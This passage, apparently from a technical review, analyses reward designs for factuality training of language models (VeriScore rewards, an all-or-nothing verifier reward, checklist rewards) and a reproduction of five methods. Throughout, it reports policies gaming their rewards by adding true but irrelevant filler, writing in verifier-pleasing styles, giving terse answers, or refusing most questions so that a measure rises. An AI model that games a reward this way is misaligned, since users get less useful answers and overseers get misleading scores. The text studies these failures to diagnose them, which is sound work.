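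Even the Bellevue answer contains statements that are on topic but tell the reader little. It gives the address twice and says that the hospital, "like many healthcare facilities", played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The win rate is an imperfect measure of filler because a judge can prefer an answer for many reasons. It is also a poor measure of accuracy. In the same study, GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B's answers to those of its non-reasoning counterpart 68.0% of the time, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. A model could therefore do well on win rate while making more mistakes, just as it can do well on precision while including irrelevant statements.

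### When filler pays

An invented example shows how much filler adds to the main model's reward. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 20 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the base model's answer. The precision term is 20/31 = 0.645, and the relevance bonus adds 0.1.

Now suppose the policy adds filler and the judge notices, so the answer loses the bonus. The answer keeps all ten unsupported claims in every row except the last, where the policy corrects one of them instead of adding filler.

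| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision term | Relevance bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 30 | 0.645 | 0.1 | 0.745 |
| With 12 filler claims | 32 | 42 | 0.744 | 0 | 0.744 |
| With 13 filler claims | 33 | 43 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| With 20 filler claims | 40 | 50 | 0.784 | 0 | 0.784 |
| One error corrected | 21 | 30 | 0.677 | 0.1 | 0.777 |

Filler starts to raise the score at the 13th claim. With 20 filler claims, the answer scores higher than the original answer with one error corrected, even though the padded answer still contains all ten errors and the judge has rejected it.

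Rewriting the precision term shows why. If U is the number of unsupported claims, F/(T + 1) equals 1 − (U + 1)/(T + 1). Here the term falls short of 1 by 11/31, or 0.355. The policy can reduce this shortfall by removing or correcting errors, which lowers U, or by adding true claims of any kind, which raises T. Adding enough true claims to double T + 1 halves the shortfall, even if every error remains.

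This also puts weak answers most at risk. An answer with 28 of 30 claims supported already has a precision term of 0.903, so even unlimited filler could not add as much as the 0.1 it would lose. For an answer with only 10 of 40 claims supported, roughly the base model's average on the biography questions, filler raises the reward overall from the 7th added claim. The incentive to add filler is therefore greatest on the subjects where the policy is least accurate, which seem to have included Leon Wildes.

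A policy might not find this strategy, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If a few filler claims were enough to lose the bonus, answers with 1 to 12 of them would score below the original, and the policy would have to skip that range to score higher. This may partly explain why a weight of only 0.1 brought the win rate above 50% in the experiment.

The bonus gives less protection against filler in two situations. First, the judge only decides which answer is better, so an answer much better than the base model's can probably include some filler and still win. Each filler claim then raises the reward, by about 0.011 for the first one in this example, and three of them raise it almost as much as correcting one error. Second, an answer that the judge would reject anyway has no bonus to lose, so filler raises its reward from the first claim. Many of the trained model's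 answers may have been in this position, since it won only about 54% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o, although the judge in the reward was a different model and may have decided differently.

A larger μ would reduce the incentive to add filler, but it would give more influence to an 8-billion-parameter judge instructed to ignore factual errors. Chen and colleagues report no run with a μ above 0.1.

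### Safeguards

Chen and colleagues evaluated the policy with different models from those that had supplied the reward. They went back to the original VeriScore and replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o.

However, changing the verifier could not reveal filler, because both verifiers credit any supported claim. The model with the lowest win rate had the highest score on the separate verifier, 74.5%. Only GPT-4o's comparisons revealed the problem, and Chen and colleagues had included them to make sure that the model didn't produce accurate but irrelevant answers. Without those comparisons, the model trained on precision and detail would have looked like a clear improvement on the main model, judging by precision and the number of supported claims.

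Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that training against one verification stack (a particular combination of claim extractor, search engine and verifier) may adapt the model to that stack's preferences and quirks. They describe using different models for evaluation as an attempt to reduce this risk, and don't claim to have removed it. Rewarding filler is a good example of a quirk that can remain when the models change.

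They also didn't have people check the answers, which they considered too expensive at an estimated $4 per answer. That estimate comes from work on biographies, and checking answers to open questions may well cost more. Still, at that price, checking 100 answers from each of two models would have cost $800, a small expense for a project with dozens of high-end processors. The annotators could also have marked which claims were irrelevant.

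### Counting different things

Researchers knew before the Meta study that padding could raise a text's score from such checkers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, pointed out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating ten times that he is a human. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could easily exceed 80% precision while conveying no substantial knowledge.

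Jiang and colleagues propose filtering the extracted claims before they reach the verifier. The filter removes claims that follow from other claims in the answer and gives little weight to claims that one could guess about almost any subject, such as that a person exists or is famous. This would stop the Biden trick but probably not the answer about Wildes, because facts about immigration law can be varied and specific. For such cases they also offer a yes-or-no test of relevance, similar to the one in SAFE that Song and colleagues had rejected.

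*Eat Your Precision* (2026) defines precision as the share of statements that are both correct and necessary, in training that uses rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer to each prompt). In the invented example, if the 20 original supported claims are all necessary, adding 20 filler claims would lower this precision from 20/30 to 20/50, whereas it raises the corresponding term in Meta's formula from 0.645 to 0.784. The policy would therefore have a reason to leave filler out. But a language model has to decide which statements are necessary, and it can make mistakes about that too. The reward may, for example, discourage useful background that the grader considers superfluous.

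*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives an answer a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, instead of counting supported claims.

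## Rewarding answers in which no contradiction is found

The all-or-nothing reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* removes the direct gain from filler claims. An answer without contradictions already scores the maximum of 1, so adding a claim can only leave the score unchanged or lower it to 0. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released the method in October 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICML 2026. They used GRPO to continue training two finished reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

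### One verdict for the whole answer

The researchers prepared the evidence before training, in steps 1 and 2 below. Steps 3 and 4 repeat throughout training.

1. The researchers took questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 picked out the ones whose replies contained checkable facts.
2. They searched Google with a reference answer to each question and saved up to ten web pages. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages. The paper calls the reference answer "ground truth", but it is probably the reply that an OpenAI model gave in the original conversation.
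3. The policy writes eight answers to a question. For each answer, a word-matching search program picks the eight most similar chunks of text from the pages saved for that question. A chunk is 512 tokens long.
4. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the question, the whole answer and the eight chunks, and looks for a contradiction.

The verifier does not split the answer into claims, so each answer needs one call instead of dozens. This made scoring two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward. The saved pages are fixed, but the wording of an answer still affects which chunks the verifier reads.

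The verifier receives eight chunks for the whole answer, however long it is. A VeriScore reward built for comparison retrieved four chunks of 256 tokens for every claim, so an answer with 30 claims could draw on up to 120 chunks, though many would be repeats. With only eight, the verifier may not receive the passage that contradicts a false detail. A policy could in principle hide an error by surrounding it with text about another aspect of the subject, so that different chunks are retrieved. The study doesn't report whether this happened.

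Under the verifier's instructions, an omission is not an error, and an answer containing information absent from the documents still scores 1 as long as nothing in it contradicts them. The abstract describes the reward as 1 only when the output is "entirely factually correct", a stronger condition than the verifier checks.

The study used the original form of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of the group's scores. If only one of the eight answers passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. So if all eight answers contain an error and the verifier misses the error in one, that answer gets the largest advantage the method can give.

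### Results for the Qwen3 models

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims in long answers that the evidence did not support, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about other real-world subjects. The next column gives the percentage of short questions that the model got wrong when it was free to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers the model's replies to everyday instructions over a fixed opponent's, corrected for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

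| Further training | Hallucination rate, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

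The model became more accurate mostly by making fewer claims. On biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. This evaluation required support, so it counted invented details that no document mentioned as hallucinations, even though the training reward would not have penalized them. If the policy had learned to write many such details, the number of unsupported claims should have stayed high.

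The all-or-nothing reward also did better than the VeriScore reward on Qwen3-4B, reducing the hallucination rate from 66.2% to 37.7%, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore. The AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the all-or-nothing reward and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

The size of these gaps is open to doubt. For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the advantage on long answers came from the biographies (45.8% against 51.7%), and the two rewards almost tied on the other set (29.2% against 29.5%). The paper describes its VeriScore reward without mentioning a relevance term, which had improved answer quality in Meta's experiments, so the low AlpacaEval score may belong to a weaker version of Meta's recipe. The researchers also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps to protect the model's other skills, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. They chose stopping points using the same general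 tests that they report, which probably inflates the scores of every method in the table.

The gap is widest on short questions because the reward counts "I don't know" as a success. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When made to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

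### Short answers and the KL penalty

A policy that answered "I don't know" to every question would earn a perfect reward. The reward also favors longer answers that make fewer claims. If the verifier finds a contradiction in each claim with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time, one with 14 claims 49%, and one with a single claim 95%.

The restraint on this comes from GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the KL penalty. Training maximises

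reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.001, the researchers found that the policy exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. With β = 0.003 it kept its detail.

The model used in this experiment is not named in the text, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, since the main Qwen3-8B run used β = 0.001 without any such collapse and the main Qwen3-4B run used 0.003. The safe value of β therefore seems to depend on the model, and anyone applying the method to a new model would have to search for it.

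The abstract of the 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical result that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. A standard formula for objectives of this form may explain why. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every answer with a reward of 1 gets the same factor, so these answers keep their relative proportions. A reward with many levels would favour some passing answers over others and so change the model's style more.

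Real training can miss this ideal because a small β barely penalizes large departures from the starting model. Suppose the policy always gave one short reply that the starting model would have given once in a million times. The KL term would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so the penalty would be 0.014 at β = 0.001 and 0.041 at β = 0.003. Both are small next to a reward of 1, so a detailed policy and a terse one score almost the same on the objective.

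### Variants that the policy exploited

The researchers tried three other rewards to find out which parts of the design mattered. They plot the results without stating the numbers and do not name the model, though it is probably the same one as in the KL experiment.

One variant kept the verifier and the documents but asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a binary verdict. Under its instructions, 0 to 2 means high confidence that the answer contains an error, 5 means uncertainty, and 8 to 10 means high confidence that it contains none. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier scored higher. A confident or tidy style can raise a score from 6 to 8 without changing any fact, and GRPO rewards the difference. With a binary reward, style affects the reward only when it changes the verdict.

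Another variant again checked claims separately and rewarded the share that the documents did not contradict. The policy wrote true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. This reward encourages filler, since an answer with 3 contradicted claims out of 30 scores 0.90, and adding 20 uncontradicted claims raises the score to 0.94.

The last variant turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward by passing any answer that scored at least 0.5. It remained sensitive to style and also hurt general quality. The threshold was low enough that an answer with 10 supported claims out of 30 could pass by adding 10 supported filler claims. Having only two reward levels was therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. The researchers attribute their own reward's success to combining two levels with a judgment of the whole answer.

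They do not report how many irrelevant claims any of these runs produced. The explanation that the policy shifted to true but less relevant claims is based on the fall in AlpacaEval results and on reading examples, though it agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw at Meta.

### When the documents are silent

The rewards differ most on claims that the documents don't mention. The table applies three rules to invented answers, and the scores follow from the definitions.

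| Answer | Share of claims supported | Share of claims not contradicted | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten invented claims that no document mentions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten true claims that no document mentions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five supported claims and five that no document mentions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine supported claims and one contradicted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

None of the study's training runs isolated claims that the documents never mention, but the formula for the ideal policy shows which answers the all-or-nothing reward favors. The "error-free" answers that the method preserves are the answers that pass the verifier, and these can contain inventions. Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers to a question are entirely true, 20% contain an invention that no document mentions, and 60% contradict a document. The ideal policy would drop the contradicted answers and keep the others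 in their old proportions, so half of its answers would contain an invention.

Unsupported claims became much rarer in the biographies, which suggests that this effect was small in practice. Guesses about a person's dates, schools and jobs probably contradict some saved page fairly often, and a single contradiction loses the whole reward. A policy that can't tell which guesses will be contradicted therefore does best to guess less. This protection should be weaker where fewer saved pages could contradict a guess.

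Evidence often neither supports nor contradicts a claim, so the choice of rule matters. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and used a smaller model to check up to ten claims from each article checked. For subjects that have a Wikipedia page, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. The average score would be about 0.68 if only supported claims counted and 0.99 if all uncontradicted claims did. If the contradicted claims were spread randomly, about 89% of ten-claim articles would contain none and earn the full all-or-nothing reward. A model this accurate would learn little from such a reward, because most groups of answers would contain few failures. Qwen3-8B makes many more errors, so it gets a stronger signal.

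Requiring support has the opposite problem, since true claims that the documents omit earn no credit. Suppose one answer makes ten true claims, six of which the documents support, and another makes only those six. Factual precision is 0.6 for the longer answer and 1 for the shorter one, so the policy learns to drop four true claims. Both answers score 1 under a rule that penalizes only contradictions.

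The effect of poor search also depends on the reward rule. The researchers point out that if all the retrieved documents are irrelevant, a rule that looks only for contradictions gives every answer the same score, so the policy gets no useful signal but isn't misled. A rule that requires support can favor an answer because the search happened to find passages for its claims and not for those of competing answers.

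### The same two rewards on five models

*Only Say What You Know*, from Peking University and Microsoft, retrained five models with both rewards and found much smaller gains. The researchers used a VeriScore reward with Meta's terms for detail and relevance, then scored all the models with VeriScore. The table gives factual precision and F1, averaged over five sets of questions. F1 combines precision with recall (supported claims relative to a target).

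| Model | Precision, before | Precision, VeriScore reward | Precision, all-or-nothing | F1, before | F1, VeriScore reward | F1, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
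| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points on F1, and neither is consistently ahead. Neither reward raised precision by more than 2.5 points on any model. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% before training to 29.6% after. In the original study, the same model's hallucination rate on biographies fell by 30 points.

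Differences in the evaluation can't easily explain a gap that large, so the training probably differed too. The description of the two rewards gives their formulas but no KL weight or number of steps, and the original study suggests that the method is sensitive to both. The researchers were also comparing these rewards with their own method, so they had less reason to tune the rewards. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the rewards don't work, but better evidence that the formula alone doesn't guarantee the original gains.

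F1 can't show whether the all-or-nothing reward keeps answers more useful, because it gives credit to supported claims whether or not they are relevant. The two Llama models improved their F1 by including more supported claims, with no real gain in precision.

The researchers' own method uses the verifier to prepare training examples instead of to score live answers. It has four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
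2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the researchers label the step reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps.
4. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer.

The model then has to judge how reliable its own reasoning is before it answers. Precision for Qwen3-8B rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Here too, the model gained accuracy partly by making fewer claims. Because the labels are based on whether the search found support, true steps that it could not confirm also tend to drop out of the answers. VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final scores, which gave the method an advantage over the all-or-nothing reward in this test.

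### Checklists and a truthfulness model instead of search

Another way to avoid live search is to do all the checking before training. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a Baidu project, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the starting model write eight answers to each of about 13,000 questions. A small model extracts the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B checks each one against ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. For their 14-billion-parameter policy, this produced about 693,000 verdicts, of which 79.6% were "supported", 3.8% "contradicted" and 16.6% "not addressed".

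The supported claims become a checklist of about eleven facts per question, after a filter removes duplicates and unimportant items. The supported and contradicted claims together train a truthfulness model, which estimates from memory how likely a claim is to be true. During GRPO, three scores make up most of the reward:

- the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly
- the share of checklist facts it gets right among those it states at all, whether rightly or wrongly
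- the average truthfulness estimate over all the claims in the answer

In the best setting, the truthfulness estimate had half the weight and the two checklist scores had a quarter each. Smaller terms covered general quality, format and length. Li and colleagues report that computing these rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a FActScore reward. Preparation took about 20 hours, but later runs can reuse the results.

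The next table compares versions of the 14-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained with different parts of the reward. LongWiki, LongFact and Factory are sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rates are how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall on LongWiki | Win rate on LongFact | Win rate on Factory |
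|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.66 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.68 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

The truthfulness model alone produced the highest FActScore and the least useful answers, the same pattern of caution as in the other studies. The checklist counteracted this by rewarding a fixed set of facts. Claims not on the list add nothing to the checklist score, so filler can raise the reward only through the truthfulness average.

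The method doesn't solve the problem of claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Li and colleagues left these "not addressed" claims out of the truthfulness model's training, but the policy will still write them, and the truthfulness model has to score them. It judged 83% of claims correctly in a test with equal numbers of supported and contradicted claims, but the test didn't measure how it handles claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover. It may well give a high score to a plausible invented claim. The truthfulness model and the policy also start from the same pretrained model, so they are likely to share some factual errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could reinforce the starting model's mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia labels to correct some of them.

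The evaluation may miss errors of this kind because Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled the claims for training, also judged the trained models' claims on all four factuality tests. For FActScore, it used the same copy of Wikipedia as in training.

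## Five factuality-training methods rebuilt and compared

Most of the training gains described so far were measured by the teams that designed the methods. In a study published in October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, from the company Factiverse and three universities, tried to rebuild five methods, including Meta's, and compare them under equal conditions. No method reproduced its published results in full, and none clearly beat the untrained model on the common benchmark. Some of the rebuilt versions received much less training than the originals, so the study is better evidence about the rewards and the verifier than about what the methods achieve with full training.

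### What each reward credits

- *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) rewards factual precision on factual questions and general quality on other requests.
- *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) rewards long answers with many supported claims, and also single sentences in which every claim is supported.
- *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) mainly rewards short answers that match a known one, and the version that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.
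- FactGRPO, the reproduction's name for the method of Chen and colleagues, rewards precision as VeriScore measures it, with a small bonus if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's.
- *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards short answers that match a known one, and adds or subtracts points according to whether the model seems to know the subject.

FLAME and FactAlign score answers before training on them. FLAME uses pairs of better and worse answers, while FactAlign needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. The other three methods score answers during training, as the policy generates them. KnowRL and FactGRPO use versions of GRPO, and FAITH uses PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

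FactAlign's labels favour long answers. Huang and Chen label an answer good only if its F1@100 is above 0.75. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, which gives exactly 0.75, so a completely accurate answer with 60 claims or fewer counts as bad. In their main experiment, the number of claims per answer rose from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

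FAITH's second term has a different weakness. Dong and colleagues sample several answers to each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and expresses it consistently. This estimate sets a bonus or penalty of 1 or 2 points. As they write the formula, the bonus or penalty depends only on the question, so every answer to that question receives the same one. A refusal then earns no more than a wrong guess, and a lucky guess earns an extra point.

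### Rebuilding the original experiments

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each experiment in its original setting. The table shows some of the main comparisons. FActScore and F1@100 are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography FActScore over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
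| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model's accuracy on the short questions it attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, average gain in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's accuracy claim held up in part. In the rebuilt version, standard preference training lowered the biography FActScore from 53.9 to 51.6, while FLAME mostly avoided a loss, going from 54.6 to 54.2. Lin and colleagues also report that the model keeps its ability to follow instructions, but the 37.7% win rate contradicts this. Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and for the original judge, which OpenAI had retired. They could not tell how much of the gap these substitutes caused.

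The FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its base model. Amatya and colleagues' attempt to retrain a smaller model from scratch failed, probably because they left out the general preference data that the original mixed with its factuality data. Huang and Chen had found in their own tests that the gain disappeared without that data.

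KnowRL's released model reproduced the published improvement in accuracy, but only because the measure excludes refusals. On 500 questions, its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and its correct answers fell from 9 to 2. Measured accuracy still rose, from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35).

The FactGRPO run was the most limited. It lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published 3,706, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80, so the policy had hardly begun to learn how to raise it. For FAITH, Amatya and colleagues lacked the data for the last stage, which corrects answers with retrieved text, and compared their result with the published version that omits that stage.

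### One benchmark for all five

To compare the methods, Amatya and colleagues used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. They used VeriScore to check the answers to 490 biography prompts and 248 general factual questions. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

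The columns labelled "relevant only" give precision after a language model had filtered out claims that did not address the prompt.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Relevant only | Precision, general questions | Relevant only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
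| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% | 17.0% |

Amatya and colleagues name two statistically significant gains over the untrained model. The first is FAITH's relevant-only precision on biographies, which they dismiss as an artifact because its answers averaged only 0.6 claims. The second is FactGRPO's F1 on biographies after the relevance filter, 0.342 against the untrained model's 0.325. They had fixed K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, at 20, and at 23 the F1 gain was no longer significant.

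Two methods did much worse on the short questions. The untrained model declined to answer 81% of the SimpleQA questions and got 15% wrong. FactGRPO declined 41% and got 53% wrong, although its correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%. FAITH declined none and got 95% wrong.

The supervised stage caused nearly all of these losses. FactGRPO's model scored almost the same on short questions before reinforcement learning as after it. On long answers, the stage after supervised training changed precision and F1 by less than three points for every method. Amatya and colleagues conclude that learning from live answers works about as well as learning from stored ones. But if neither had much effect, the experiment can't show which would be better in a longer run.

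### Filler, one-word answers and missing page titles

The Leon Wildes problem recurred with FactGRPO's policy. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then described how garden designers work. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. If the model had stopped after the disclaimer, the answer would probably have contained no claims and its precision term would have been 0. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the famous soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

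These examples come from a first run in which Amatya and colleagues accidentally left out the relevance bonus. In a second run with the bonus, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims, and 36% of the biographies contained at least one.

That 36% is weak evidence that the reward taught the model to write filler. Among the methods that wrote long answers, the share of biographies containing filler ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO was at the low end. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by 4.1. On general questions it lowered FactGRPO's precision more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The reward clearly credited filler, but the model may only have kept a habit it had before training.

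FAITH's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 after supervised training and stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning. The cause was probably the supervised data, which consisted of short answers to quiz-like questions. The matching rule didn't correct this, because it accepts an answer that is only part of the known one. It doesn't favour brevity by itself, though, since it also accepts a long answer that contains the known one.

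Biographies are a debatable test of FAITH. Amatya and colleagues count them within its scope because the FAITH paper presents the method as a general way to improve factuality, but Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions. The drop on TruthfulQA is harder to excuse because its questions can be answered briefly.

KnowRL's reward lost most of its signal on ordinary requests because only its judgment of correctness still distinguished one answer from another. Its factuality term finds evidence by looking up a Wikipedia page by title, which works when a training question names a known entity. A general question has no matching title, so the term has no evidence to check the answer against. The formatting term was also useless because the model never wrote the expected tags. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the untrained model's but fewer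 supported ones. As with the other methods, precision had already dropped after supervised training.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because the other models' answers lacked the required tags and so received −1. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards scored FLAME's answers higher than the untrained model's, but this advantage didn't appear on the benchmarks.

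### How far the checker moves the score

Changing the evidence affected the scores far more than changing the training method. Amatya and colleagues had the same verifier recheck the biographies' claims against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of ten web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other models with long answers also lost about 20 points. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, while nearly all the claims it did support also had web support.

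Part of this drop must come from true details that the article omits. The new retriever may also have missed some evidence, since it searched windows of only 25 words by matching terms. The rest could be claims that web pages only seemed to support. The comparison alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

The swap also moved FactGRPO and FLAME from below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. So the finding that no method clearly beat the untrained model holds for web evidence but not quite for Wikipedia.

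Huang and Chen had found that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to their evaluation. They searched all 33 million Wikipedia passages and asked mostly about objects and events. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released FactAlign model with the same kind of collection, it gained 3.1 points, close to the 2.7 points it gained with web search. A large collection of general articles can thus be nearly as good as the web for comparing models, but a single article leaves out too much.

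For all models with long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general questions. The drop is probably larger on general questions because it is less obvious what belongs in the answer. Almost any fact about a person's life is relevant to a biography.

Smaller choices matter as well:

- When Amatya and colleagues ran the claim extractor twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.
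- Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331, with no change in its answers.
- An answer without any claims counted as zero precision. Leaving such answers out raises FAITH's precision on general questions from 10.1% to 78.1%.
- Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.

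A reward built from these parts is unstable in the same way. A policy could receive different rewards for two identical answers because the extractor divided them differently.

### Checking the verifier by hand

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They took 50 claims from each of six models, including the untrained one, and balanced them between accepted and rejected claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones. For each claim, they judged whether the evidence supported every part of it, without using outside knowledge. If they could not tell, they counted the claim as unsupported.

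They agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, the verifier was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. Its errors were thus overwhelmingly false rejections, the opposite of the lenient judgments in the legal and medical tests.

The untrained model's average biography had 27.6 claims, of which the verifier accepted 12.0 and rejected 15.6. If the audit's rates applied to all of them, the evidence would support about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 5.5 of the rejected ones. The total would be 17.1 supported claims, or 62%, compared with the 43% that the verifier accepted. The verifier would also have accepted only about 3% of the unsupported claims. The true numbers could differ considerably, because claims on which two people agree are easier than average and the sample included general questions too.

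Two differences help explain why this verifier looked stricter than those in earlier tests. PARCEL's false claims and Verma's wrong page numbers were designed to deceive, while the audited claims came from ordinary model answers. In addition, Song and colleagues had trained this verifier for the task, whereas most of the earlier tests used general models with a prompt.

One part of the audit also supports the more worrying results. The annotators confirmed only 76% of the acceptances based on Wikipedia passages, compared with 97% of those based on web evidence. Passages from the subject's own article are always on topic, and on-topic but incomplete evidence also misled the verifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained. The verifier could be accurate with ten web results and still be too lenient with closely related text. The Wikipedia result comes from 142 claims, and probably fewer than half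 of those were acceptances.

The annotators behind the 97% figure were instructed to judge whether the evidence supported the claim, not to check whether the evidence was right, so accepting a copied error like the composer's birth year would have counted as correct. The audit therefore measures errors in judging the evidence but gives almost no information about errors in searching for it.

The relevance filter also made mistakes. Among claims where the two annotators agreed, the language model was correct on 99% of those it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed. The measured drop in precision after filtering is therefore an upper bound, and the true drop may be closer to half as large. The estimate that 36% of biographies contain filler is probably also too high, since it relies on the same labels.

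### Why light training cannot answer the question

The audit is fairly reassuring about the verifier on ordinary text. But longer training could teach a policy to write more of the false claims that the verifier accepts, as in the invented GRPO example, and the 97% would then fall.

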